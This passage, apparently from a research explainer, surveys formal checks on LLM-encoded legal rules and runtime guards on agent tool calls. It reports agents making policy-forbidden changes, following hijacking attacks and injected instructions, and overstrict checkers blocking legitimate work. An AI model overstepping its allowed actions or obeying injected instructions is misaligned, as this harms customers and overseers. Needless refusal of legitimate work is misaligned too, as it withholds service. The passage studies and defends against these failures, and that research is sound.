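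Clark and Katz (2026) tested this method in *FOL-Proof* with small, older models. They took formulas that correctly translated simple English sentences and introduced one error into each, for instance by dropping a "not" or swapping "some" and "every". On one set, the method accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22% of the wrong ones. They also had models compare each formula directly with its sentence. On longer sentences, the best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only about half of the wrong ones.

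Stronger models may do much better. Vatsa and colleagues cite their earlier finding that reasoning models recovered an equivalent access policy in 93.7% of round trips, compared with 45.8% for other models. However, a model can recover its own formula even when that formula is wrong.

FOL-Proof avoids this problem by using a hand-built grammar of English instead of a second model. The grammar produces the possible logical readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. On the longer sentences, FOL-Proof accepted all 1,000 correct formulas and rejected all 1,000 wrong ones.

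FOL-Proof only works for sentences that the grammar and the conversion to logic can handle. When Clark and Katz required it to approve every sentence in a reasoning problem, every answer the system gave was correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions in one collection and 70.2% in the best one. These collections use short, regular sentences, so the system would probably abstain far more often on a regulation full of nested exceptions.

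Grammar also allows readings that nobody intends. FOL-Proof accepted formulas that mean "no A is P" as translations of "some A is not P". In a fare policy, this misreading could turn "some ticket is not refundable" into a rule that no ticket is refundable.

### Choosing which way to be wrong

Even if no method can guarantee the right formula, a company can try to control whether a wrong one is too strict or too lenient. Acar and Goldweber have a model write several versions of a requirement, and a solver orders them from strict to lenient. For the requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated", the strictest version might require a certificate and a signed token, the next only a certificate, and the most lenient any valid credentials.

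The search starts with a strict version of the rule that satisfies the requirement. Before moving to a more lenient version, it asks a language model whether the additional requests this would allow still satisfy the requirement. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly answers "yes", since a wrong "no" just leaves the rule stricter than necessary.

This method produced no unsafe formula in the 20 cases that experts reviewed. When the same model instead judged each version as a whole, it chose an unsafe one in 25% of cases and rejected all of them in another 30%. But a review of 152 further requirements found at least 3 unsafe results from the method. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the versions and answered the questions, so it could misread a requirement the same way both times.

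If the airline's conditions for `compensation_due` are too strict, the checker blocks some payments that the airline owes and also lets the agent reject those claims. The method can also search in the other direction for a lenient version, which is the strictest set of conditions that every valid claim is sure to meet. The airline could then let the agent pay only claims that meet the strict version and reject only claims that fail the lenient one, and send the rest to a person.

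### Why a proof doesn't settle what the law means

A machine-checked proof can establish that a Cedar policy never allows a payment above €600, because both the policy and the limit are formulas. It can't establish that the policy matches the flight regulation, because somebody would first have to translate the regulation into a formula, and that translation could contain the error the proof was supposed to rule out.

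AutoCedar makes this step easier to review. Before a model writes the policy, the system builds a formal target that specifies which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A person or another model approves the target in small pieces, each linked to a sentence of the source. The model then revises the policy until a solver proves that it meets the target. Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 reference policies. It produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

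The proof still depends on the target being correct. If the reviewer approves a schema in which "band member" is just a role, the target will allow members of any band to download the album. The solver will then correctly prove that the policy meets the target, and no later check can find the mistake.

The theory behind Acar and Goldweber's method has the same limit. They proved in Lean that the search never returns an unsafe formula as long as the language model never wrongly answers "yes". They also state that no proof can show that a formula captures the meaning of an English sentence.

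Experts can compare a rule with the text, but they may disagree about what the text means. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into Defeasible Deontic Logic. Only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After the coders agreed on common terms, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%.

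Some of these differences may be stylistic, but others reflect different readings of the law, and only a court can decide between those. Courts rule only on the provisions that people bring before them, so much of a statute has no authoritative translation to compare with. NOMOS and AutoCedar both link each rule to its source sentence, so a company can at least find the rules it has to change when a court reads that sentence differently.

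## What goes wrong when a language model supplies the facts?

Even if the airline encoded the flight regulation perfectly, its checker would still need facts about the case to decide a claim. Some of these facts are in databases. Others are in emails, operations logs and contracts, where a language model can find them much faster than a person but sometimes gets them wrong.

### Five kinds of wrong fact

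The airline's model could make any of these mistakes:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fact | The model overlooks a line about volcanic ash in a long operations log | The airline pays a claim it doesn't owe |
| Invented fact | Nothing shows when the passenger heard of the cancellation, and the model enters "three weeks before" | The airline rejects a valid claim |
| Wrong value or unit | A document gives the distance as 1,430 miles, and the model enters 1,430 kilometres | The passenger gets €250 instead of €400 |
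| Wrong person or date | Two passengers share a booking, and the model gives both the date on which the first one was informed | The airline may reject the second passenger's valid claim |
| Wrong legal category | The model treats a pay strike by the airline's own pilots as a strike by airport staff | The airline rejects a valid claim under the amended rules |

Anyone who compares the predicates with the documents can spot a wrong distance, but a wrong legal category is harder to spot because every detail the model took from the documents may be accurate.

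*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on categories in Chinese criminal law that can look much alike, such as theft and fraud, or robbery and extortion. When at least one provision from a group of similar ones applied, the model picked exactly the right ones in 58.6% of cases. It was much more likely to leave out a provision that applied (39.4%) than to choose a similar one that didn't (6.4%).

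Chen and colleagues then built LexGuard, in which one model extracts facts as a prosecutor would and another as a defence lawyer would. Both link each fact to a passage in the text, and a solver checks which provisions the facts satisfy. LexGuard picked exactly the right provisions in 88.7% of cases, and omissions fell to 9.7%.

Some older models had serious trouble assigning facts to the right person. DISC-LawLLM, a model specialized in Chinese law, scored 69.3 out of 100 when it had to name the provisions that applied to a case, but only 1.0 on another set of cases, where it had to name the provisions for each suspect. GPT-5.2 scored about 76 on both. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds.

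### Twelve facts at 97% each

Small error rates add up when a verdict needs many facts. If it needs n independent predicates and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

probability that all are right = pⁿ

A model that is 97% accurate on each of 12 predicates gets all of them right in only about 69% of cases. To reach 95%, it would need about 99.6% accuracy on each predicate.

Errors are often not independent, though. If the model confuses two flights mentioned in one email, it may get the date, the distance and the cause wrong together. The average is still 0.36 errors per case, but the errors are concentrated in fewer cases. The share of error-free cases would be 97% if all 12 predicates always failed together, and 64% if no case ever had more than one error. If the airline knows only that each predicate is 97% accurate, it can conclude only that the share lies between those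 two figures.

One error can also affect many cases. If a cancelled flight had 180 passengers, one wrong decision about the cause of the cancellation produces up to 180 wrong verdicts. An airline that audits its claims should therefore spread its sample across many flights.

A wrong fact also changes the verdict only if the verdict depends on it. Suppose the model gets each of the three predicates in the rule for `compensation_due` right 97% of the time, independently of the others:

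| True situation | What has to go wrong to change the verdict | Verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled, late notice, ordinary cause | any error | 0.97³ ≈ 91.3% |
| Cancelled, late notice, extraordinary cause | the model misses the cause and gets the rest right | 1 − 0.03 × 0.97² ≈ 97.2% |
| Cancelled, early notice, extraordinary cause | the model misses both exceptions but not the cancellation | 1 − 0.03² × 0.97 ≈ 99.9% |

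Accuracy is lowest on valid claims because they depend on all three predicates. If most claims in a test set are invalid, the overall accuracy will overstate how well the system works for passengers who are owed money.

### When nobody mentions a fact

A missed exception reverses the verdict in any engine that treats unproved facts as false. If the model overlooks the volcanic ash, the engine concludes that the airline must pay. It would reach the same verdict if the log contained an ordinary cause or no cause, so you can't tell from the verdict that the model missed something.

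When the missing fact is a condition of the rule, the verdict changes in the opposite direction. Dutch bankruptcy law lets the person who winds up a bankrupt company undo certain transactions that harmed its creditors. For example, a director might "buy" the company car by writing off a loan the director claims to have made to the company. The company must have acted voluntarily, and it must have known, or ought to have known, that the deal would harm creditors. If the company got something in return, the other party must also have known, or ought to have known, about the harm.

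Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, wrote these rules by hand in Catala, a programming language for statutes, and had language models supply the facts. In one case, all three models they tested found no proof that the debtor knew of the harm, so the program wrongly let the transaction stand. The court had accepted that the debtor knew because nobody had sufficiently disputed it. The text given to the models contained little sign of this, so more careful reading might not have helped.

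In the same case, the Mistral model placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy order, which would have created a presumption of knowledge. The mistake didn't affect the verdict, because the program compared the dates itself, but Mistral's written explanation still relied on the presumption.

The system in *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes through the GDPR article by article, and the model can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". For the EU's AI Act, the system uses multiple-choice questions instead, most with a "none of the above" option. One of the paper's examples shows why such options are needed. Someone accepts ChatGPT's terms and conditions, and the consent looks valid until one learns that the person is under 13.

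Recording the doubt doesn't help if the rules treat "not sure" the same as "no". In one test case, Microsoft told its users about changes to its privacy policy. Under the GDPR, a company needs at least one legal ground for processing personal data. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" for consent and for a legal obligation, and "not sure" for whether a contract made the processing necessary. The rules returned "prohibited" because no ground clearly applied. The benchmark's answer was "permitted", although Li and colleagues think the processing may have been illegal.

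This may help explain their mixed results. On the AI Act, asking the questions instead of asking directly for a verdict raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, from 71.2% to 88.1%. On the GDPR, it lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 92.0% to 83.1%. The benchmark's answers probably assume ordinary background facts. A model can fill these in when it answers directly, but the rules require someone to establish them.

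Three models each found unknown factors in at least 98% of the test cases, on average about five to seven per case. An airline that sent every claim with an unknown fact to a person might therefore send nearly all of them. It should send only those in which the unknown fact could change the verdict. If the passenger had three weeks' notice, for example, the cause of the cancellation doesn't matter. A solver can check whether an unknown fact matters by setting it to true, then to false, and comparing the verdicts.

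### Vehicles in the park

Some predicates remain uncertain even when every fact is known. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains this problem, known as open texture, with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, a toy car or a tank that serves as a war memorial. A perfect description of the tank would not settle the question, because the doubt is about the word "vehicle". According to Hart, a judge has to use discretion in such cases.

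"Extraordinary circumstances" is a similar term. In *Wallentin-Hermann v Alitalia* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether it covers technical problems with an aircraft. The court reasoned that airlines routinely face such problems, so fixing one that results from poor maintenance is part of an airline's normal activity. According to the summary of the judgment on Lexploria, a legal research service, a technical problem counts as extraordinary only if it stems from events that are not inherent in the airline's normal activity and are beyond its actual control. The court's examples were a hidden manufacturing defect that affects safety, and damage caused by sabotage or terrorism.

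The ruling lets the airline replace one vague predicate with two more precise ones, `inherent_in_normal_activity` and `beyond_control`. It also settles some cases, so the airline can encode a rule that a failure to maintain the aircraft is never extraordinary. But it doesn't settle the claim from Lisbon, where the log entry includes both fog and a crew that had run out of permitted hours. Fog is beyond the airline's control, while planning crew rosters is part of its normal activity. Someone still has to decide whether the fog or the crew's hours caused the cancellation, and whether keeping a spare crew ready would have been a reasonable measure.

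In the amended regulation, the European Parliament and Council adopt the court's two conditions and add a list of events that meet them. According to the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026), the list includes natural disasters, war, bad weather and strikes by airport staff. It settles many common cases, but a program can't treat it as complete, because other events can also meet the two conditions. Heinz's *Air passenger rights reform* (2026) reports an airline association's complaint that the list leaves out technical defects affecting flight safety. Such defects will still need case-by-case decisions. The airline still bears the burden of proof, even for a listed event.

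Heydari and Leowald draw on the philosopher John Horty to explain how precedents reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a court bans a moped from the park because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The decision ranks danger above recreation, so a later court must also ban a motorized scooter that is just as dangerous. The later court must allow a child's tricycle, because nothing about the tricycle would justify a ban. But no court has weighed emergency use, so the later court can either ban or allow an ambulance, and its decision extends the ranking.

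Heydari and Leowald expect the area of doubt to shrink as rulings accumulate. However, someone has to judge whether the scooter is as dangerous as the moped before the precedent applies, and people can disagree about that too. In the Dutch study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 cited the same earlier judgment for opposite conclusions in a dispute over money that a company had passed on to a third party. Gemini applied the judgment by analogy and concluded that the payment had harmed creditors. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two cases because this payment corrected a bank's mistake, and it found no harm, as did the court.

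Giving the models up to ten earlier judgments, plus related rulings from other courts in the same disputes, made no clear difference to their scores. Each model's facts led to the correct verdict in 6 or 7 of 10 cases with or without this material. The models did fairly well on whether a transaction was voluntary and whether it harmed creditors, with F1 scores of at least 0.75 out of 1. They scored no more than 0.25 on who knew what. Most of the cases came from a law journal that selected them for their legal interest, so routine cases may be easier.

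Heydari and Leowald propose a legal AI system with two tiers of guarantee. For calculations such as deadlines and taxes, it would prove that the result follows from the encoded rules. For open-textured questions, it would certify only that the argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the one before. In the airline's case, the system could prove that a distance of 2,300 kilometres leads to €400. For `extraordinary`, it could confirm that the argument covered both of the court's conditions, the cause and the possible measures, but not that its conclusion was right. Neither guarantee covers the facts. If the model misreads a date in a letter, the system will calculate the wrong deadline and still prove that it follows from the rules.

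### A hundred tax cases

The tax experiment by Jurayj and colleagues shows how many errors remain when the rules are correct. Its 100 cases come from a collection called SARA. Besides having models write their own Prolog, the researchers had them calculate the tax directly from the text. In a further test, the engine used the hand-written Prolog version of the statutes, so the model only had to encode the case. For this, it received five similar cases with correct encodings as worked examples. The table shows how many answers were correct, wrong and withheld, in that order:

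| Model | Direct answer | Model's own Prolog | Hand-written statutes and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

Writing Prolog helped o3 but reduced GPT-5's correct answers from 76 to 53. It also reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 13, because a program that fails to run produces no answer.

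With the hand-written statutes, GPT-5 still got 9 cases wrong and withheld 5 answers. These failures must come from how it encoded the cases, since the engine solves all 100 correctly from the hand-written encodings. SARA describes events with 61 predicates, and its statutes recognize some facts in only one of several reasonable forms. GPT-5 may therefore have understood some of the cases it failed but encoded them in a form that the rules don't match. The worked examples show the model which form to use, but the researchers always supplied them together with the hand-written statutes, so their separate effects can't be determined from the results.

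GPT-4.1 did better at this task than o3, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may teach models to work through a calculation themselves, although this task only requires them to map the text accurately onto predicates.

The study also estimates what the errors would cost a company that offered tax filing and paid for its own mistakes. Each case adds one of these amounts:

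```
tax overstated                             the whole overstatement
tax understated by more than $5,000
  and by more than 10% of the true tax     20% of the understatement
no answer                                  $270
anything else                              $0
```

The average over all cases is the break-even price, the least the company could charge without losing money, ignoring the small cost of running the model. The $270 is what an average American spends on filing taxes, so a system that never answered and sent everyone to a professional would break even at $270. GPT-5's direct answers had a higher break-even price, $299, even though 76 of them were right. When GPT-5 wrote its own Prolog, the price fell to $123, although only 53 answers were right. With the hand-written statutes and examples, it fell to $16.

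The size of the errors matters as much as their number. With the hand-written statutes, GPT-4.1 had one more correct answer than GPT-5 and one fewer wrong, but its break-even price was $248. A few large errors can raise the price this much, and the estimate is based on only 100 cases, with a margin of error of ±$342. The formula also assigns no cost to understating someone's tax by $4,000, but a $4,000 cost to overstating it by the same amount.

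Requiring two attempts to agree lowered the price for GPT-4.1 but raised it for GPT-5. When GPT-4.1 encoded each case twice for the hand-written statutes, its wrong answers fell from 8 to 5 and the price fell from $248 to $40. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 9 to 6, but its price rose from $16 to $29. The paper's discussion links the $16 to the double check, but its results list that figure for a single attempt. The increase comes entirely from five more withheld answers at $270 each, so the wrong answers the check removed had cost nothing under the formula.

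The two attempts can also use different methods, which makes them less likely to share a mistake. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match the result from the hand-written statutes, none of the 47 accepted answers was wrong. But the system withheld the other 53 answers, mainly because the direct method was often wrong, and the price was $143.

### One question for each predicate

Researchers have long divided legal problems between rules and a component that learns from examples. Boven and colleagues trace the approach to Split-Up, a 1995 system for Australian family law that combined rules with neural networks trained on past judgments. Holzenberger and Van Durme, who both worked on the tax experiment, had treated encoding cases as a separate task in *Connecting symbolic statutory reasoning with legal information extraction* (2023). Information extraction means turning text into structured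 data.

Several systems from 2026 simplify the task further by asking the model a separate question about each predicate. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, use this method to check non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiation policy. One of the rules concerns agreements that protect spoken information if someone confirms it in writing. An agreement breaks the policy if it allows more than ten days for this. The model has to answer three true-or-false questions:

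- Does the clause cover spoken information?
- Does it require written confirmation?
- Is the deadline ten days or less?

If the clause allows 30 days, the answers are true, true and false. The model quotes the text that supports each answer. A solver then applies the rule and flags the clause, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the agreement complies with the policy.

Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard by checking five agreements against 95 guidelines, which gave 475 decisions that the company's lawyers had verified. With GPT-4.1, PolicyGuard was right in 93.4% of cases, but a program that never found a violation would have been right in 86.5%. The F1 score for finding violations is more informative. PolicyGuard scored 73.7, while the same model scored about 43 at best when it judged compliance directly.

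Part of the improvement came from clearer rules. In a separate test, the model's accuracy when judging directly rose from 76.1% to 84.4% after the researchers added a more precise wording of each rule to the original guideline. Most of the remaining improvement presumably came from the separate questions and the solver.

Before using a rule, PolicyGuard tests it on a clause that breaks the policy and revises the rule or its questions if the rule misses the violation. This test can't reveal a question that the model answers "true" too often, because that error would only make the rule flag more clauses. Also testing the rule on a compliant clause would help catch the error.

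PolicyGuard was also very consistent. Over ten runs, it made the same decision every time in 97.0% of cases and the right decision every time in 92.1%. So in 4.9% of cases, or about 23, it must have been wrong in all ten runs. These cases make up roughly three quarters of its errors in a typical run, and running the system again would not have exposed them.

### Records, quotations, abstentions and people

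The airline can avoid many errors by taking facts from its records instead of from prose. The booking system stores the distance in a known unit, and a passenger can't change it by writing a persuasive message. Chen and colleagues showed how easily text can mislead a model. When they added irrelevant expert opinions, emotional language or instructions to reach a certain verdict, GPT-5.2 chose the same provisions as before in only 5.7% of cases. LexGuard, which uses a solver, did so in 26.0%, so most of its choices changed too.

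When a fact exists only in prose, the model should extract the raw value and let the program draw the conclusion, as with the dates in the Dutch case. It also helps to write rules that depend on as few extracted facts as possible. In C-Trace's noise test, the only rule that never failed was the one that didn't use the deleted labels. Records can still be wrong, as with the cancellation notice that went to a travel agency, and no database has a reliable field for `extraordinary`.

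Quotations help catch facts that the model invents. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the document, and a person can then quickly judge whether they support the answer. Quotations do little to catch facts that the model misses, because someone would have to read an entire operations log to confirm, for example, that it doesn't mention volcanic ash. Quotations will also be useful to the airline under the amended regulation. According to the European Parliament, an airline that refuses compensation will have to tell the passenger exactly which extraordinary circumstance it relies on.

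Abstention is useful only if the signal that triggers it helps separate wrong answers from right ones. On the legal grounds for processing data, GPT-4o-mini marked something as unknown in 68.6% of the cases it got wrong and in 39.9% of those it got right. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the two figures were almost equal, so these marks would not have helped anyone find its errors. Agreement between several attempts is another possible signal, but as with Amazon's redundant translations, it doesn't reveal a misreading that all the attempts share.

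A person should decide the remaining, open-textured predicates, at least until the courts have settled them. This need not take much staff time if the person answers only the question that requires judgment. Whether fog or bad rostering grounded the plane is the same question for everyone on board, so a member of staff can decide it once, before the first claim arrives, and the checker can use the answer for all 180 passengers. A mistake would also affect all of them, so it may be worth having a second person check the decision.

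## How much do checks on tool calls change what agents do?

A checker that refuses every tool call prevents every violation, but it also blocks the legitimate calls the agent needs to do its work. An airline testing a checker on its claims agent therefore has to count, in the same runs, the violations the checker stops, the legitimate calls it refuses and the claims the agent still settles correctly.

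The airline also needs to know how consistent the agent is. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks, while another solves each task half of the time. Both succeed in 50% of their runs, but if each task is run five times, the first agent solves 50% of the tasks all five times, and the second only about 3%.

The effect of a check depends partly on what the agent does after a refusal. If a check blocks a €600 payment, the agent may correct the amount to €400, repeat the same call, or give up.

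### Four checks on an airline agent

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured most of this on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark on which Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS. The benchmark's airline tools carry out well-formed calls even when the written policy forbids them. For example, if the agent cancels a ticket against the policy, the tool reports success. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error, so nothing in the transcript would have alerted an operator.

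The four checks are short, handwritten Python functions that read the proposed call and the database. One blocks cancellations that the policy rules out because of the fare, the timing, the insurance or a flight already taken. The others block wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record that the agent hasn't read. The agent receives the reason each call was blocked and can try something else. The system fails open, meaning that the call goes ahead if a check crashes.

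| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, runs completed | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The same, repeated with 750 new runs per version | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tasks completed in all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, runs completed | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Both models are now old. The GPT-5.2 result also comes from one set of 250 runs per version, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points. Success could rise for the same reason as with NOMOS: the benchmark checks the final database, which a forbidden change usually spoils.

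Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which the checks blocked at least one tool call. On those tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

The four checks varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution, counting a refusal as right if the solution also avoided the call. The cancellation check was right in all 161 cases, the passenger-number check in all 9, and the check for unread records in 70 of 90. The baggage check was right in only 2 of 42 cases, so it mostly obstructed legitimate work. Success fell only when the researchers removed the cancellation check, which suggests that this check produced nearly all of the improvement. Because overall success rose despite the faulty baggage check, the fault could not have been found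 from the success rate alone.

The cancellation check used the booking record, not the customer's claims, so it was particularly useful when a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, compared with at most 1 in 16 without them.

Checks added little where the tools already enforced their own rules. In the benchmark's retail domain, for instance, the cancellation tool rejects orders that are no longer pending. On eight retail tasks, success went from 40 of 64 runs without checks to 37 of 64 with them, largely because a bug in one check blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

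The size of the gain also depends on the choice of tasks. In the same runs, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4 on eight airline tasks selected because they often led to violations. Reddy and colleagues also tested the checks on the tasks they had chosen them for, and they did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt.

### Datalog rules on newer models

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to test FORGE, which first circulated as PCAS. Its rules are written in Datalog, the query language that Rego extends. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, so a rule can block an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file may have influenced the email.

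The researchers translated the airline and retail policies into several dozen rules each. They then ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four times on each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks:

| | Runs completed, without → with FORGE | Tasks completed in all four attempts, without → with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7% → 81.5% | 58.0% → 67.3% |
| Retail | 86.3% → 87.4% | 71.9% → 74.6% |

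As in the study by Reddy and colleagues, the airline tasks benefited more. GPT-5.2 gained the most there, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. But some of GPT-5.2's gain can't be due to refusals. On the 31 airline tasks where FORGE never refused any of GPT-5.2's calls, the share completed in all four attempts rose from 51.6% to 64.5%. That increase must come from chance or from sorting the tasks by what happened in the runs with FORGE.

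An agent can also complete a task while breaking the policy. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up product data before authenticating the customer, and 13 of these runs received full marks because the final database was correct. Both policies tell agents to make only one tool call at a time. Agents broke this rule in about a third of the airline turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE, because neither the benchmark's scoring nor the Datalog rules covered it.

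On AgentDojo, the hijacking benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o with two different sets of rules in the same engine. The strict set refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The other looks at where the individual arguments came from, so it can allow a payment to a recipient whom the user named:

| | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
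| No defence | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| Strict rules | 1.5% | 32.2% |
| Rules on individual arguments | 1.7% | 57.3% |

The two sets stopped almost the same share of attacks, but the strict one prevented far more legitimate work. Even with the better set, the agent failed more than a quarter of the tasks it could complete without a defence.

### From hand-written rules to generated ones

In AgentSpec, a rule names an event, some conditions and a response. For example, before a bank transfer to someone outside the family, the software asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) first wrote rules by hand for 25 kinds of risky code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, found 58 harmless and let those run.

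For a household robot, AgentSpec's rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The car obeyed the law in every run of the driving test, but that test had only eight scenarios. The researchers had also written the rules for risky code from descriptions of the risks in the test. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught about 87% of the risky code and 71% of the hazardous household tasks, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

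Progent's rules allow or forbid calls by tool name and arguments. A language model writes the rules for each request and revises them as the agent learns more. An SMT solver checks whether each revision would allow any new calls. If it would, the revision needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed approval.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) simulated a careless user by automatically approving every revision to the rules. With GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten settings, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

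VeriGuard has a language model write both a Python function that checks actions and the formal conditions that the function must meet. The system tests the function, and a program verifier tries to prove that it meets the conditions. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a person must still confirm that the conditions express what the user wanted. At runtime, another model call extracts the facts that the function needs, which can also introduce errors.

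None of the attacks in Agent Security Bench succeeded against VeriGuard with any of the four models tested. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 99.8% without an attack. VeriGuard also made no mistakes in a test of rules on who may read which hospital records.

IBM's ToolGuard compiles a company's policy documents into guard code for each tool before the agent starts work. The code then runs before each tool call. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard's results on the airline tasks of τ-bench as encouraging but preliminary.

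### After a refusal

Miculicich and colleagues also compared five ways of responding to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on Agent Security Bench:

| Response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the agent's action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call, without explanation | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
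| Block the tool call, explain and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the violation helped the agent finish its work, but only blocking stopped every attack.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested whether explaining a refusal helps agents complete their runs. They wrote the τ²-bench policies in Lean and tested five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Without a checker, the agents completed 72.7% of their runs. With one, they completed 68.9% when it reported only that a call had not run, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance.

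Explanations had a clearer effect on what agents did next. They reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, partly because agents repeated themselves less. When refusals came without explanations, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 different actions. With explanations, the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly, for example after getting the customer's confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

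The recovery rate reported by Sankar and colleagues seems very low beside FORGE's results. Palumbo and colleagues report that agents still completed 52 of the 68 airline runs in which FORGE had refused a call (76.5%), and 108 of 131 such retail runs (82.4%). The FORGE study used stronger models, but the two studies also counted different things. If an agent proposes a forbidden cancellation, accepts the refusal and correctly tells the customer no, Palumbo and colleagues count a completed task, while Sankar and colleagues count no recovery because the agent, correctly, never carried out the refused action.

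Agents recover from a refusal most easily when the message names the missing step. In another test of FORGE, agents researching drug side effects had to get approval before querying a US government database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With it, they received 40 refusals, each naming the tool that grants approval. The agents used that tool, and all 15 runs ended with the right answer.

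A simulation study reports a similarly high recovery rate, but for a fixed script rather than a language model. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulated medical evacuations in which the script, acting as planner, had to deliver a casualty's record to a suitable facility. The script did not know the rules on sharing records, and without a checker it broke them in 77.0% of 400 runs. Adding a checker eliminated the violations but reduced deliveries from 100% to 85.0%.

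The checker refused at least one call in 308 runs, and 80.5% of these still ended in a permitted delivery. In the other 60, the planner could not reach any permitted facility. The planner recovered whenever recovery was possible because it was scripted to try the next facility or request the missing authority. The 80.5% therefore reflects how often the researchers left a permitted route open, and is weak evidence of how a language model would react.

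Kekatos and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, in 12 runs per condition. Malicious instructions led it to a forbidden result in 6 runs without the checker and in none with it. Even without malicious instructions, the checker refused an average of 4.6 calls per run.

Some agents never recover from a refusal. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. An airline could limit the damage by passing a claim to a person after the second identical refusal.

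The checker could also propose a correction itself. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for a similar call that the policy allows. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, most often by changing a refund's destination to the original payment method. The search ran on recordings, so nobody knows yet whether agents would make good use of such suggestions.

A checker can't make an agent act. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this with a system that tracks the whole procedure during a conversation and prompts the agent about missing steps.

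### Why the results can't be ranked

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent and FORGE both reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo to between 1% and 2%, Progent from 39.9% and FORGE from 25.2%. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the harmful call, even if the checker blocks it. When Palumbo and colleagues corrected for this, the attack success rate under their more permissive rules fell from 1.7% to 0.8%.

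Counts of violations depend on who wrote the rules. On τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues counted 66.3% of the unguarded airline agent's changes as violations. Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 unguarded runs across three domains. The two teams tested different models and also counted violations against different rules.

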